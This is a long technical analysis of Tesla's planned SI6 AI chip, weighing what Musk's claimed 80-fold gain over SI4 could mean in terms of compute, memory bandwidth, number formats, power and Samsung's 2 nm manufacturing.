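If the 80-fold figure refers to raw compute, SI6's peak rate of multiplications and additions per second is 80 times SI4's. At the same clock speed and in the same number format, SI6 would need 80 times as many circuits for these operations as SI4.

The 80-fold figure could also describe the gain in effective performance on one kind of operation. Softmax is the obvious candidate, because a dedicated circuit could speed it up far more than the rest of the network. This reading fits Musk's phrase "by some metrics" and the limit to "select cases" that Tom's Hardware reported in April.

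Most readers will probably take the 80-fold gain to mean effective performance on a whole model. A driving network would then process 80 camera images in the time SI4 needs for one, or Optimus would get 80 movement decisions instead of one. This is the hardest meaning to satisfy, because if any step gained less than 80-fold, another would have to gain more to offset it.

Raw and effective performance differ largely because chips spend much of their time moving data. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, points out that main memory cells take tens of nanoseconds to respond, while a transistor switches in less than one. Adding arithmetic circuits does not speed up a chip when it is waiting for data.

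Extra circuits can also sit idle because the network has too little work for them at a given moment. Suppose one step of a network needs 100,000 multiplications that could all happen at once. SI4 has 27,648 multiplying cells, by the count described earlier, so it needs four clock cycles. A chip with 16 times as many cells needs one cycle and leaves more than three-quarters of them idle. Its peak rate is 16 times SI4's, but it finishes this step only four times as fast.

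SemiAnalysis distinguishes between strong scaling, a speed-up that holds for problems of every size, and weak scaling, a speed-up that appears only when the problem grows with the computing power. A data centre can often enlarge the problem by processing many users' requests together. A car has to process each set of camera images as it arrives, so Tesla would need larger networks to make full use of a much larger chip. The company is already moving that way with the much larger network in version 15 of its driving software.

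### From 80 times to TOPS

The speed implied for SI6 depends on how the 80-fold gain is divided between raw compute and efficiency. Efficiency here means anything that lets a chip finish a task sooner without raising its peak rate of arithmetic.

| What makes up the 80 | Raw compute over SI4 | SI6 if SI4 has 216 to 576 TOPS | SI6 if SI4 has 250 TOPS | SI6 if SI4 has 122 TOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
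| Raw compute alone | 80 times | 17,280 to 46,080 | 20,000 | 9,760 |
| Raw compute × 20, efficiency × 4 | 20 times | 4,320 to 11,520 | 5,000 | 2,440 |
| Raw compute × 16, efficiency × 5 | 16 times | 3,456 to 9,216 | 4,000 | 1,952 |
| Raw compute × 8, efficiency × 10 | 8 times | 1,728 to 4,608 | 2,000 | 976 |

The table's only published estimate is the range of 17,280 to 46,080 TOPS, from Tom's Hardware. The rest is inferred from Musk's remarks, and Tesla has confirmed none of it.

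The 16-fold row is based on the explanation that SI5's 40-fold gain combines eight times the raw compute with five times the efficiency. If SI6 doubles the raw compute and keeps the same efficiency, the gain is 16 times five, or 80. The 20-fold row is based on Musk's later statement that SI5 has about ten times SI4's raw compute. Doubling that gives about 20, so efficiency would have to contribute a factor of four to reach 80.

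In the 8-fold row, SI6 has no more raw compute than SI5 and gets its whole advantage from wasting less time. The design gives some reason to consider this possibility. In June IT之家 reported that nearly half of SI6's neural-network units would have fast memory on the chip itself, so they would not have to wait for main memory. Such memory takes up silicon that Tesla could otherwise fill with arithmetic circuits, and Musk wanted to keep the chip the same size.

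The Tom's Hardware estimate is also the closest thing to an outside assessment of the 80-fold gain. According to 快科技, Tom's Hardware cautioned that the result depends on how SI4 is measured, that nobody knows which number formats SI6 will support, and that the figures are for reference only. A bigger problem is that the estimate treats the entire 80-fold gain as raw compute, as the SI5 estimate did with the 40-fold gain. Dividing by the factor of five for efficiency gives 3,456 to 9,216 TOPS.

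Musk's figures make 80 times the raw compute very unlikely. If SI5 has 8 to 10 times SI4's raw compute, SI6 would need 8 to 10 times SI5's to reach 80 times SI4's, on the same area of silicon and the same process. Musk promised a doubling. In a typical design, switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers could at most double that again, and only if the promised doubling doesn't already come from that switch.

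A comparison with Nvidia's hardware supports the same conclusion. Nvidia rates its Blackwell Ultra data-centre processor at a peak of 15,000 trillion operations per second (TOPS) with 4-bit numbers. That processor uses two pieces of silicon, each about a full reticle in size. At 17,280 TOPS, SI6 would be faster with a quarter of the silicon. Samsung's process is newer than the one Nvidia used, but it is unlikely to account for a fourfold difference.

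Tesla could avoid the limit on area by putting several large pieces of silicon into one package, and the slides describe SI6 as a multi-chip module. Four or five pieces, each with twice SI5's raw compute, would bring the total to about 80 times SI4's. This is improbable because SI6 is planned to have at most twice as much memory as SI5, which would be very little for a package with 8 to 10 times the raw compute.

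The lower rows of the table agree better with what Musk has said about Nvidia. According to Teslarati, he said one SI5 is roughly in the class of Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, and a pair is in the class of its successor, Blackwell. An SI6 that matches a pair of SI5s would therefore be in Blackwell's class. With the commonly quoted 250 TOPS for SI4, the 16-fold row gives 4,000 TOPS, slightly more than twice the H100's 8-bit speed.

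HardverFokusz published a figure of 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS for SI5. Doubling it gives a similar result for SI6, 4,000 to 5,000 TOPS, but the SI5 figures may not be independent of the 250 TOPS baseline.

The choice between 16 and 20 is less certain because it depends on whether Musk's figure of eight or his figure of ten is closer to the finished SI5. The 8-fold row is also possible, but Musk's comparison with two complete SI5 chips suggests at least some increase in arithmetic.

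### How much faster a whole network would run

Suppose SI6 runs the operations that suit it best 80 times as fast as SI4 and everything else 16 times as fast. If the favoured operations take up a share p of SI4's running time, the gain for the whole task is

1 ÷ (p/80 + (1 − p)/16)

A hypothetical task might take SI4 100 milliseconds, including 20 on the favoured operations. SI6 would finish those operations in 0.25 milliseconds and the remaining work in 5, for a total of 5.25 milliseconds, or about 19 times as fast.

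Improving the favoured operations further would hardly help. If they took no time at all, SI6 would still need 5 milliseconds for the rest, and the gain would be 20-fold. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law: as other parts of a task get faster, the part that improves least increasingly determines the total time. For a 40-fold gain, SI4 would have to spend three-quarters of its time on the favoured operations, and for an 80-fold gain, all of its time.

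The 20% in the example is invented, but it is roughly the largest share of its capacity that HW3 usually lost to delays. SI4 may lose more, but it would have to be wasting at least four-fifths of its capacity now for a 16-fold gain in raw compute to become an 80-fold gain on a whole network. That would be a remarkable amount for a chip whose performance, by Musk's account, Tesla's engineers have repeatedly doubled.

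One of Musk's own comparisons gives nearly the same result as the example. In June, IT之家 put one SI5 at five times the computing power of the two SI4 chips in a current Tesla, and reported that SI6 would double the SI5's power. One SI6 would therefore be ten times as powerful as today's two-chip computer, or 20 times as powerful as one SI4. In December, a month after the slides became public, IT之家 repeated the fivefold figure in its report on the shareholder meeting.

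Musk described this in April as "useful" compute, so it may be the closest Tesla has come to giving a figure for a whole network. Doubling it gives a better guide than the 80-fold figure to what a driver or a robot would gain from SI6, although the result is also a forecast for a chip that doesn't exist.

### The case for counting finished work

Tesla has a good argument for not measuring performance by peak arithmetic at all. A driver benefits when the car recognises a pedestrian in time, however many operations that takes. SI4's TOPS figure also doesn't reflect the tenfold gain in efficiency that Musk reports for its driving software since early 2025.

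The argument is stronger for Tesla than for most chipmakers because Tesla writes the software its chips will run. It can measure how long each operation takes on SI4 and then design SI5 and SI6 to speed up the slow ones. Teslarati quotes Musk as saying that SI5 "will punch far above its weight" for this reason. If he is right, a comparison in TOPS will make Tesla's chips look worse than they are.

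Readers can check a claim about finished work only if they know what the work was. The reports of the slides mention no network, number format or test behind the 80, so nobody outside Tesla could repeat the measurement, even with an SI6. Tesla also has an incentive to choose a task that shows a large gain. If a chip ran softmax 80 times as fast and a complete network 19 times as fast, Tesla could accurately report either number.

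Nvidia's description of Blackwell Ultra is more specific. Nvidia names the 4-bit format behind the 15,000 trillion operations per second. It separately claims that attention, the part of a network that relies on softmax, runs up to twice as fast as on earlier Blackwell chips, because Nvidia doubled the speed of the circuits that handle functions such as powers of e. Customers can therefore see that the twofold gain applies only to attention. If Nvidia had multiplied that gain by the gain in ordinary arithmetic, the result would have been larger but much less informative.

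Nvidia's headline figures can also mislead. Electrek, an electric-car news site, compared SI4 with Nvidia's vehicle computer, Thor, and warned that Thor's figure of 2,000 trillion operations per second is for 4-bit numbers. Electrek could find out which number format Nvidia had used, but that is not yet possible for SI6.

### Compute per wafer

In June 2026 Musk made another claim about SI6 that is easy to confuse with the 80. IT之家 quotes a post on X in which he said that, allowing for yield, the chip might set a new record for usable compute per wafer. A wafer is the round disc of silicon, usually 300 millimetres across, on which a foundry makes many chips at once before cutting them apart. The measure is

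usable compute per wafer = chips per wafer × share that work × compute per chip

The 80-fold figure compares one chip with another. Compute per wafer measures how much computing performance a foundry gets from one disc of silicon, so a chip can score well on it without being especially fast.

For example, a wafer has room for roughly 130 half-reticle chips or 60 full-reticle chips. If there were one fatal defect for every 10 square centimetres, scattered at random, about 65% of the smaller chips would work, but only 42% of the larger ones. The foundry would get about 85 working small chips or 25 working large ones. If each large chip is twice as fast as a small one, 25 of them match 50 small ones, so the wafer of small chips delivers about 70% more compute.

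This exaggerates the advantage somewhat, because manufacturers can often switch off a damaged part of a large chip and sell the rest. Musk may have written "usable" in his post to allow for that.

The record would matter to Tesla even if SI6 were slower than Nvidia's best processors. Foundries charge by the wafer, and Tesla wants chips for large numbers of robots, so more compute per wafer means cheaper chips or more of them. The claim also fits Musk's promise that one SI6 will match two SI5s while being the same size as one. If as many chips per wafer worked, each wafer would deliver twice as much compute as a wafer of SI5s.

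Musk did not say which chip holds the current record or which number format his figure uses, and the yield he factored in was itself a forecast.

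## Memory, number formats and power

Main memory bandwidth increases less than arithmetic speed from SI4 to SI5, so the newer chips may spend more of their time waiting for data. Musk has said how much memory SI6 will have, but Tesla has not disclosed how fast the chip will read it.

### The slower of two jobs

A chip reads weights from main memory while it calculates, so a step takes at least as long as the slower of the two jobs:

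time ≥ the longer of (operations ÷ peak rate) and (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth)

A network with 10 billion 8-bit weights takes up 10 GB. If it divides the camera images into 1,000 patches and applies every weight to every patch, it performs 10 trillion multiplications and as many additions, or 20 trillion operations. The chip can use each weight for all 1,000 patches before fetching the next, so it needs to read each weight only once.

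SI4 takes 80 milliseconds to do the arithmetic at the commonly quoted 250 TOPS. HW3's memory delivered about 68 GB a second, and Patel and Kostovic put SI4's bandwidth at 3.3 times that, or about 224 GB a second. At that rate, reading the weights takes 45 milliseconds, less time than the arithmetic. According to Alvarez, SI5 has about five times SI4's bandwidth, which would be 1,120 GB a second. The table's figure for SI6, 1,500 GB a second, is an assumption. It is a third more than SI5's bandwidth, which is roughly what a newer type of memory could add.

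| Chip | Arithmetic | Reading | Minimum time | Gain over SI4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI4, 250 TOPS | 80 ms | 45 ms | 80 ms | |
| SI5, 2,000 TOPS | 10 ms | 9 ms | 10 ms | 8 times |
| SI6, 4,000 TOPS (16 times SI4's raw compute) | 5 ms | 6.7 ms | 6.7 ms | 12 times |
| SI6, 20,000 TOPS (80 times SI4's raw compute) | 1 ms | 6.7 ms | 6.7 ms | 12 times |

SI6 would run this network at the same speed whether it had 16 or 80 times SI4's raw compute. The earlier estimate that SI6 might run a complete network about 20 times as fast holds only if its memory can supply data fast enough.

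Memory matters even more when a network produces its output one piece at a time, as a chatbot does with words. The chip then uses each weight it reads for one item instead of 1,000. SI4 would finish the arithmetic in less than a tenth of a millisecond but take 45 milliseconds to read the weights from memory. SI6 would be 6.7 times as fast because its memory bandwidth is 6.7 times as high, and adding more arithmetic circuits would not make it faster. The same limit would apply to a robot that plans its actions in words.

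Smaller networks that reuse their weights more are limited by arithmetic instead. With 1 billion weights and 10,000 patches, the number of operations is the same but the chip reads only 1 GB, which SI6 can do in 0.7 milliseconds. At 20,000 TOPS, SI6 would run such a network 80 times as fast as SI4. Tesla designs its own networks and can suit them to the chip, so both extremes are possible.

### 144, 96 and 72 GB

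Memory capacity determines whether a network fits on the chip. SI4 has 16 GB, a figure Musk gave in April 2026 when he described an upgrade "from 16 gigabytes to I think 32 gigabytes" per chip (Electrek, 2026). He has since given 144 GB for SI6. That is nine times SI4's capacity, so nine is the correct one of the two multiples 快科技 gives.

SI5's memory capacity changed twice in two days. Tesla originally planned 144 GB for SI5 too, which is why Wccftech's *Tesla AI5 AI Chip Taped Out, Elon Musk Shares First Pictures* gave it nine times SI4's memory. On 1 October Musk announced on X that Tesla would halve this to 72 GB and cut SI6 from 216 to 144 GB, according to IT之家's *马斯克：为推进Optimus机器人量产，特斯拉AI5芯片内存用量砍半* (2026). cnBeta's *马斯克先将特斯拉AI5芯片内存砍半 随后又上调至96GB* (2026) reported that he raised SI5 to 96 GB the next day, explaining that Tesla would otherwise be the only company using the lowest-density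 version of that memory.

| | HW3 | SI4 | SI5 | SI6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip | Up to 8 GB | 16 GB | 96 GB | 144 GB |
| Original plan | | | 144 GB | 216 GB |
| Type | LPDDR4 | GDDR6 | LPDDR5 or LPDDR5X | LPDDR6 |
| Bandwidth per second | 68 GB | About 224 GB | About 1,120 GB, if five times SI4's | Not disclosed |

The 72 GB that HardverFokusz reported on 3 October was therefore already out of date. The roadmap slides no longer conflict with Musk's statements, because six times 16 GB is 96 GB, his revised figure for SI5. This is further evidence that the slides use a single SI4 chip as their baseline. Musk settled on 96 GB only on 2 October, so the slides were probably made or updated in the five weeks between then and their publication.

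### Why Musk cut the memory

Micron, an American memory maker, had forecast that each humanoid robot would need more than 200 GB of working memory. An X user multiplied this by 10 billion robots and got 2 trillion GB, about 44 times what the world's factories make in a year. Musk replied with his announcement that Tesla was cutting the memory in both chips to secure enough for Optimus and lower its cost.

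The shortage extends well beyond robots. LPDDR is low-power memory developed for phones, and it suits any battery-powered device. 박 (2026) explains in *메모리 부족에 옵티머스 '다이어트'…AI6 D램 216→144GB* that AI data centres have also begun to use it to save electricity, and that memory makers prioritise these more profitable server products. SK hynix, for example, makes 192 GB LPDDR modules for Nvidia's servers. Even after the cut, one SI6 would use as much LPDDR as 9 to 12 of Samsung's most expensive phones.

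In July, ten weeks before the cut, Musk said Tesla had secured stable deliveries from Micron on reasonable terms despite rising prices, according to *«Если кто-то сможет создать чип лучше, я с удовольствием пожму ему руку»* (Jin, 2026). Perhaps those deliveries did not cover the number of robots he has in mind.

Musk expects the cut to have a "negligible effect on performance", in the words of IBTimes UK's *Tesla Cut AI Chip Memory Specs for Optimus* (2026). He thinks bandwidth is more likely than capacity to be the bottleneck, and the planned bandwidth has not changed. A simple calculation supports this view. If a robot makes 30 decisions a second, an SI5 with a bandwidth of 1,120 GB a second can read about 37 GB per decision, so no single decision could use all 96 GB, let alone 144.

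Memory that the chip doesn't read for every output can still be useful, however. A robot may keep separate networks for walking, handling objects and conversation in memory so that it doesn't have to load them from slower storage when it switches tasks. Some large networks also use only a fraction of their weights for each output, and that fraction changes each time. A third less memory is a real loss for such uses. 박 points out that Musk's prediction is a design judgement that Tesla can confirm only once the chip and the robot are in production.

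### AI4.5 and the bandwidth limit

Tesla has apparently already cancelled one chip because of a lack of bandwidth: AI4.5, a planned revision of SI4 for cars. In April Musk said it would have twice SI4's memory and about 10% more compute and bandwidth. By November he had cut the memory from 32 to 24 GB because of its price, and said that limited bandwidth would have made it hard to use all 32 GB anyway, according to 央视财经's *项目取消！马斯克放弃了，原因曝光* (2026). On 2 December The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that he had abandoned the chip. Tesla has not confirmed this.

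*Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the trouble to Tesla's switch to LPDDR5X memory, which was meant to save energy but left AI4.5 unable to move data fast enough. LPDDR5X is faster only than older low-power types, though *메모리 너무 비싸"…테슬라, AI6 이어 AI4.5도 용량 25% 축소설* (박, 2026) had described it as the faster memory. SI4 uses GDDR6, developed for graphics cards, which carries about 14 billion bits a second on each wire, while the fastest LPDDR5X parts carry about 10.7 billion. On SI4's 128 data wires, the switch would reduce the bandwidth from 224 to about 170 GB a second. Adding wires would make up the difference but would require redesigning part of the chip, which is a lot of work for a modest upgrade.

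SI5 and SI6 also use LPDDR. As new designs, they can have more wires from the start, but the number is unknown. To reach Musk's figure of 96 GB, each of the 12 memory packages on his April sample of SI5 has to hold 8 GB, which LPDDR achieves by stacking several pieces of silicon. A package of graphics memory holds only 2 or 3 GB, so 12 would hold at most 36 GB. This rules out Shilov's estimate of 768 to 1,536 GB a second, which assumed that the packages were graphics memory on 384 wires.

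LPDDR packages commonly have 32 or 64 data wires. With 64 per package, the fastest LPDDR5X would give SI5 about 1,030 GB a second, close to five times SI4's bandwidth. With 32, it would give half that, far short of Musk's fivefold figure.

### LPDDR6, SRAM and the absence of HBM

Tesla plans to use LPDDR6, the next generation of low-power memory, in SI6. Its higher bandwidth addresses the second half of the rule by shortening the time spent reading. The industry standard for LPDDR6 allows up to 14.4 billion bits a second per wire, about a third more than the fastest LPDDR5X. If SI5 uses plain LPDDR5, which carries 6.4 billion, bandwidth per wire could more than double. If SI5 uses the fastest LPDDR5X, SI6 would need about 50% more wires to double SI5's bandwidth along with its arithmetic.

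Tesla plans to give nearly half of SI6's neural-network units on-chip SRAM, according to IT之家. Data that a unit needs again can stay next to its circuits, so the chip reads less from main memory, although main memory itself doesn't get faster.

At full speed, HW3's two grids together took in 768 GB of inputs and weights a second, but main memory supplied only 68 GB a second. The chip could keep its grids busy only because each unit had 32 MB of SRAM and used the same numbers many times. Since every unit in HW3 had some SRAM, the plan for SI6 probably means a much larger amount beside half of its units, but IT之家 gives no size.

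SRAM takes up a lot of silicon because it normally needs six transistors for each bit, while main memory needs one transistor and a capacitor. TSMC has reported a density of about 38 million bits per square millimetre for its 2 nm process. If Samsung's density is similar, 100 square millimetres of SRAM, nearly a quarter of the half reticle Musk wants for SI6, would hold less than half a gigabyte, or about 5% of the 10 GB network in the example. Keeping that share of the weights on the chip would cut the reading time only from 6.7 to 6.3 milliseconds.

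A network of 400 MB would fit on the chip, and its speed would depend on arithmetic alone. On-chip memory also helps large networks by holding the results that each layer passes to the next. Results that don't fit have to travel to main memory and back. The example ignores this traffic, which can be heavy with many high-resolution cameras.

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, would relieve the bottleneck more thoroughly. It places stacks of memory chips beside the processor and connects each stack with 1,000 or more wires. 快科技 reports that many carmakers are considering HBM for their next generation of chips, which would make the chips more expensive, and that Tesla will probably not use it in SI6. Cost is the obvious reason for a chip that goes into millions of robots. Limited supply is likely another, since data-centre processors already take most of the HBM produced.

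Tesla made the opposite choice for D3, its training chip, abandoning a design centred on SRAM in favour of stacked HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap*. During training, the chip has to store the results of every layer until it has worked out how to adjust the weights, and those results need far more space than SRAM offers.

### Number formats and the comparison with Nvidia

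Shorter numbers ease both limits, since a chip can usually do twice as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones and has about half as many bytes to read. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, too few to cover both large and small weights, so in Nvidia's 4-bit format each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scaling factor. This brings the total to 4.5 bits per number, so the 10 GB network shrinks to 5.6 GB and SI6 could read it in 3.7 milliseconds.

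Smaller number formats also let the same memory hold more weights. SI6's 144 GB would hold 144 billion 8-bit weights or about 256 billion in Nvidia's 4-bit format. But the network may make more mistakes with less precise weights, so engineers often keep the most sensitive layers at 8 bits or more.

Nvidia's Rubin is rated at 17.5 petaflops (17,500 TOPS) with 8-bit or 6-bit numbers. With 4-bit numbers, it is rated at 35 petaflops for training, exactly twice the 8-bit figure, and 50 for inference. The higher inference figure includes a gain from compressing data in the hardware.

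Musk claimed in July that SI6 will be the world's most powerful chip for use inside devices. Thor, Nvidia's chip for cars and robots, is a useful comparison. Nvidia rates the robot version at 2,070 TOPS with 4-bit numbers and 1,035 TOPS with 8-bit numbers. The table compares SI6 with Thor and SI4, assuming SI4 runs at 250 TOPS.

| SI6's raw compute | Against Rubin, if SI6's figure is 8-bit | Against Rubin, if 4-bit | Against Thor, if 8-bit | Against Thor, if 4-bit |
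|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 times SI4 (20,000 TOPS) | 114% | 40% | 19 times | 10 times |
| 20 times SI4 (5,000 TOPS) | 29% | 10% | 5 times | 2.4 times |
| 16 times SI4 (4,000 TOPS) | 23% | 8% | 4 times | 1.9 times |
| 8 times SI4 (2,000 TOPS) | 11% | 4% | 1.9 times | About equal |

SI6 could thus be slightly faster than Rubin or run at one twenty-fifth of its speed, and nothing Tesla has published rules out either. The number format alone changes the result nearly threefold. If the circuit count is right and SI4 runs at only 122 TOPS, the 16-fold reading gives about the same result as the bottom row.

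The comparison with Thor is somewhat unfair to Tesla because Nvidia's ratings for Thor assume that half the weights are zero and that the chip skips them. Without this assumption, the ratings halve and every multiple in the last two columns doubles.

Like Blackwell Ultra, Rubin has about four times the silicon planned for SI6. A quarter of Rubin's 8-bit speed is 4,375 TOPS, close to the 4,000 TOPS implied by the 16-fold reading.

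Rubin's memory is far ahead of SI6's under any interpretation. Nvidia lists 288 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 22,000 GB a second, about 15 times what the example assumes for SI6. Thor is much closer, with 128 GB of LPDDR5X and a bandwidth of 273 GB a second. SI6 would have only an eighth more memory than Thor, but its bandwidth would be more than five times as high if the assumed 1,500 GB a second is right. For a robot, the faster memory may be more useful than the additional TOPS.

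SI6 will compete with later processors than Rubin, which is already shipping, while even the earliest estimates put SI6 in the second half of 2028. At its developer conference in March 2025, Nvidia scheduled a larger version, Rubin Ultra, for the second half of 2027, with a target of 100 petaflops in 4-bit inference. A new generation called Feynman was to follow in 2028 with another type of HBM, but Nvidia gave no speed for it. An SI6 with 4,000 TOPS at 4 bits would have 4% of Rubin Ultra's target speed, but it would also be much smaller and cheaper, and several could share a job in a data centre.

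### Power

Tesla has not disclosed SI6's power consumption, and most of the figures for earlier generations are estimates. Alvarez gives about 100 watts for HW3, 160 to 200 for SI4 and up to 800 for SI5 under heavy load, with Tesla trying to bring SI5 closer to 250 in optimised use. Another figure for HW3 is 72 watts when running Tesla's own software.

| | Power | Speed | TOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
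| HW3 computer, two chips | 72 to 100 W | 144 TOPS | 1.4 to 2 |
| SI4 computer, two chips | 160 to 200 W | 500 TOPS (commonly quoted) | 2.5 to 3.1 |
| SI5, one chip | 250 to 800 W | 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS | 2.5 to 10 |
| SI6 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unknown |

The upper end for SI5 is unrealistic. Chips save power mainly by running at a lower clock speed and voltage, so an SI5 limited to 250 watts would probably not reach its top speed. At 800 watts it would do no more arithmetic per watt than SI4, and most of its gain would come from using more electricity.

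*Elon Musk reveals new information on Tesla's AI5 chip for self-driving* lists three times SI4's efficiency per watt among SI5's planned features. The page is a weak source, a repost of an older article, but the figure is a useful check. One SI4 chip accounts for about 80 watts, half the 160 on the computer's label. If SI5 has 8 to 10 times the raw compute and is three times as efficient, it draws 213 to 267 watts, close to the lower estimate of 250. A 40-fold gain at the same efficiency would require about 1,070 watts, more than any published estimate. The threefold figure therefore fits Musk's numbers for raw compute much better than it fits his 40-fold figure.

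For SI6, the gain in performance per watt depends as much on the missing power figure as on the meaning of the 80:

| If SI6 draws | Gain per watt if 80 times as fast as SI4 | If 20 times | If 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 W | 26 times | 6.4 times | 5.1 times |
| 500 W | 13 times | 3.2 times | 2.6 times |
| 800 W | 8 times | 2 times | 1.6 times |

SI6 may well need more power than SI5. A new process node usually lets each transistor switch with less energy, but Musk expects SI6 to use the same process as SI5. Doubling the arithmetic would roughly double the power used for it, unless Tesla uses shorter numbers or improves the circuits. The additional SRAM should help, since reading a bit from memory on the chip takes much less energy than fetching it from a separate memory package.

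A data centre can easily supply 800 watts to a chip, but a walking robot can't for long. Tesla's 2022 Optimus prototype had a 2.3 kWh battery. An 800-watt chip would drain it in less than three hours, and a 250-watt chip in about nine, even if the motors used no power. Nvidia's Thor chip for robots draws between 40 and 130 watts. At 130 watts, its 8-bit rating is about 8 TOPS per watt, or 4 if it skips no zeros. An SI6 with 4,000 TOPS in the same format would match the higher figure at 500 watts and the lower one at 1,000.

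## Who will make SI6, and how

Musk says that Samsung will make SI6 in Taylor, Texas, and the roadmap slides specify a 2 nm process. By Samsung's own figures, moving from 7 nm to 2 nm gives about three times as much arithmetic from the same area of silicon. The rest of a 16-fold or 80-fold gain would have to come from a larger chip or a better design.

### The Samsung contract

On 28 July 2025 Samsung disclosed a large chip order without naming the customer. Musk revealed on X that it was Tesla, and three days later Samsung's *Single Sale and Supply Contract* (2025), an updated regulatory filing, confirmed it. The contract is worth 22.76 trillion won, about $16.5 billion, and runs from 24 July 2025 to 31 December 2033. Tesla pays nothing in advance. The value and dates may change, and Samsung warned investors that the contract could be amended or terminated.

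Samsung is withholding the main terms until the end of 2033, so the filing does not mention a chip, a process or a plant. Musk supplied some of those details in posts quoted by The Korea Times' *Samsung foundry wins $16.5 bil. chip order from Tesla*. He wrote that Samsung's new Texas plant would be "dedicated" to SI6, that the $16.5 billion was "just the bare minimum", and that actual output would probably be several times higher. He also wrote that Samsung had agreed to let Tesla help make production more efficient, and that he would walk the production line himself.

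*Samsung Foundry bags $16.5B contract with Tesla* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2025) reported that the order was the largest in the history of Samsung's foundry business, and put that business's losses for the previous year at more than 4 trillion won. Hutcheson (2025), in *Samsung and Tesla's $16.5B Deal*, attributed the order to Tesla's need for advanced chipmaking capacity in the United States and Samsung's need for money, so it did not mean that Samsung had solved its manufacturing problems.

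The market research firm TrendForce reported that Tesla has since asked for another 24,000 wafers a month on top of the about 16,000 in the original contract, for a total of 40,000. Teslarati's *Tesla to discuss expansion of Samsung AI6 production plans* attributes the report to the Korean trade publication The Elec. Neither company has confirmed an increase.

The original volume of 16,000 wafers a month is consistent with the contract's value of $16.5 billion. In 2025 trade publications reported a price of about $20,000 a wafer for Samsung's 2 nm process. At that price the contract would pay for about 830,000 wafers, or a little over four years of production at the original volume. The contract lasts almost eight and a half years, which leaves about four years to finish the plant and increase production.

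### What a 2 nm process can supply

A newer process lets a designer cut power at the same clock speed or raise the clock speed at the same power, but not both in full. Samsung has published figures for each step between 7 nm and 2 nm. The last row of the table shows these figures multiplied together.

| Step | Area of the same circuit | Power at the same speed | Or speed at the same power |
|---|---|---|---|
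| 7 nm to 5 nm (published 2019) | 20% less | 20% less | 10% more |
| 5 nm to second-generation 3 nm (2022) | 35% less | 50% less | 30% more |
| Second-generation 3 nm to 2 nm (2025) | 5% less | 7% less | 5% more |
| 7 nm to 2 nm | 51% less | 63% less | 50% more |

These are a manufacturer's best-case figures, and the final step, to 2 nm, brought smaller gains than Samsung had forecast. In 2023 it predicted 12% more speed or 25% better power efficiency.

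Halving the area of each circuit doubles the number that fit on a chip, and running them 50% faster brings the total gain to threefold. SI6 may also be larger than SI4. Tesla has not published SI4's area, but if it is close to the 260 square millimetres of HW3's chip, the half reticle Musk wants for SI6 would be about 1.65 times as large.

| | If SI4 is a 7 nm chip | If SI4 is a 5 nm chip |
|---|---|---|
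| Gain from more circuits per area | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| Gain from a faster clock | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Gain from more silicon | 1.65 times | 1.65 times |
| All three together | 5 times | 3.7 times |
| Left for the design, if raw compute rises 16-fold | 3.2 times | 4.4 times |
| Left for the design, if raw compute rises 80-fold | 16 times | 22 times |

A threefold or fourfold gain from design is plausible. Tesla has already removed the graphics and image processors from SI5, which leaves more room for arithmetic, and 4-bit numbers could provide a factor of two. No comparable list of improvements accounts for a 16-fold or 22-fold gain. The table also assumes a generous gain from the manufacturing process, because a 50% faster clock would take SI4's neural-network units from 2.2 to 3.3 GHz. Nvidia's large processors run at about 2 GHz, and Tesla may well prefer to use less power.

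If Tesla keeps SI4's clock speed and uses the 2 nm process only to reduce power, each operation would need 63% less energy. One SI4 chip draws about 80 watts, so SI6 would draw about 470 watts with 16 times the raw compute and about 2,400 watts with 80 times, as much as an electric kettle. The same calculation gives about 240 watts for an SI5 with 8 times the raw compute, close to Tesla's target of 250 watts in optimised use.

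The manufacturing process contributes even less to the doubling from SI5 to SI6, because SI6 could benefit only from a later variant of the same 2 nm generation.

### Variants of the 2 nm process

Samsung offers or plans several such variants, and neither company has announced which one SI6 will use. 快科技 reports that Tom's Hardware considered three of them possible, but this was speculation based on Samsung's public plans and the chip's expected date.

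SF2A is a process for car chips, which have to survive heat, cold and vibration for many years, so it puts reliability ahead of speed. SiliconANGLE's *Tesla signs $16.5B chip manufacturing contract with Samsung* (2025) noted when the deal became public that it was unclear whether Tesla would use a car-grade process.

SF2P is designed for speed. Samsung has promised that chips made with it will run 12% faster or use 25% less power than chips made with the company's first 2 nm process, and take up 8% less area.

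In most chips, the wires for power and data share the layers above the transistors. SF2Z moves the power wires to the back of the silicon, which leaves more room for data wires and reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors. A Samsung executive said in 2024 that this makes a chip 17% smaller and 8% faster. Together, those gains would increase the arithmetic a chip can do per square millimetre by about 30%.

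A fourth variant, SF2P+, may be the most likely. It is a third-generation version of Samsung's 2 nm process, and in August 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* reported that Samsung would equip the Taylor plant for it. A plant can run more than one variant, so the others remain possible.

### The multi-chip module

A multi-chip module combines several pieces of silicon on one base, so it can exceed the reticle limit and do more arithmetic than any single piece. It also wastes less silicon, because a defect ruins only one small piece and the manufacturer can test the pieces before assembling them.

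The base, called a substrate, has to be larger and carry finer wiring than in a conventional package, and a fault late in assembly can ruin every piece on it. Moving data between the pieces also takes energy, typically roughly one trillionth of a joule per bit over short links, so exchanging 1,000 GB a second would use about 8 watts.

Tesla has not published the module's cost, but it is reportedly spending heavily on substrates. *Elon Musk sécurise 5 ans d’approvisionnement Samsung pour les robots Tesla* (Loupia, 2026) reported in October that Tesla would pay about $830 million towards enlarging a factory in Sejong, South Korea, owned by Samsung Electro-Mechanics, a sister company of the chipmaker. In return, Tesla would receive substrates for its AI chips from 2029 to 2033.

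The module makes it less clear whether "SI6" in the 80-fold claim means the processor or the whole package. The memory multiple on the slides must be for the whole package, since the memory is on separate silicon, and the performance multiple probably is too. The difference matters only if the package contains more than one processor. The SI5 sample that Musk showed in April had a single processor surrounded by memory. If SI6 has the same layout, the 80-fold gain applies to both the processor and the package.

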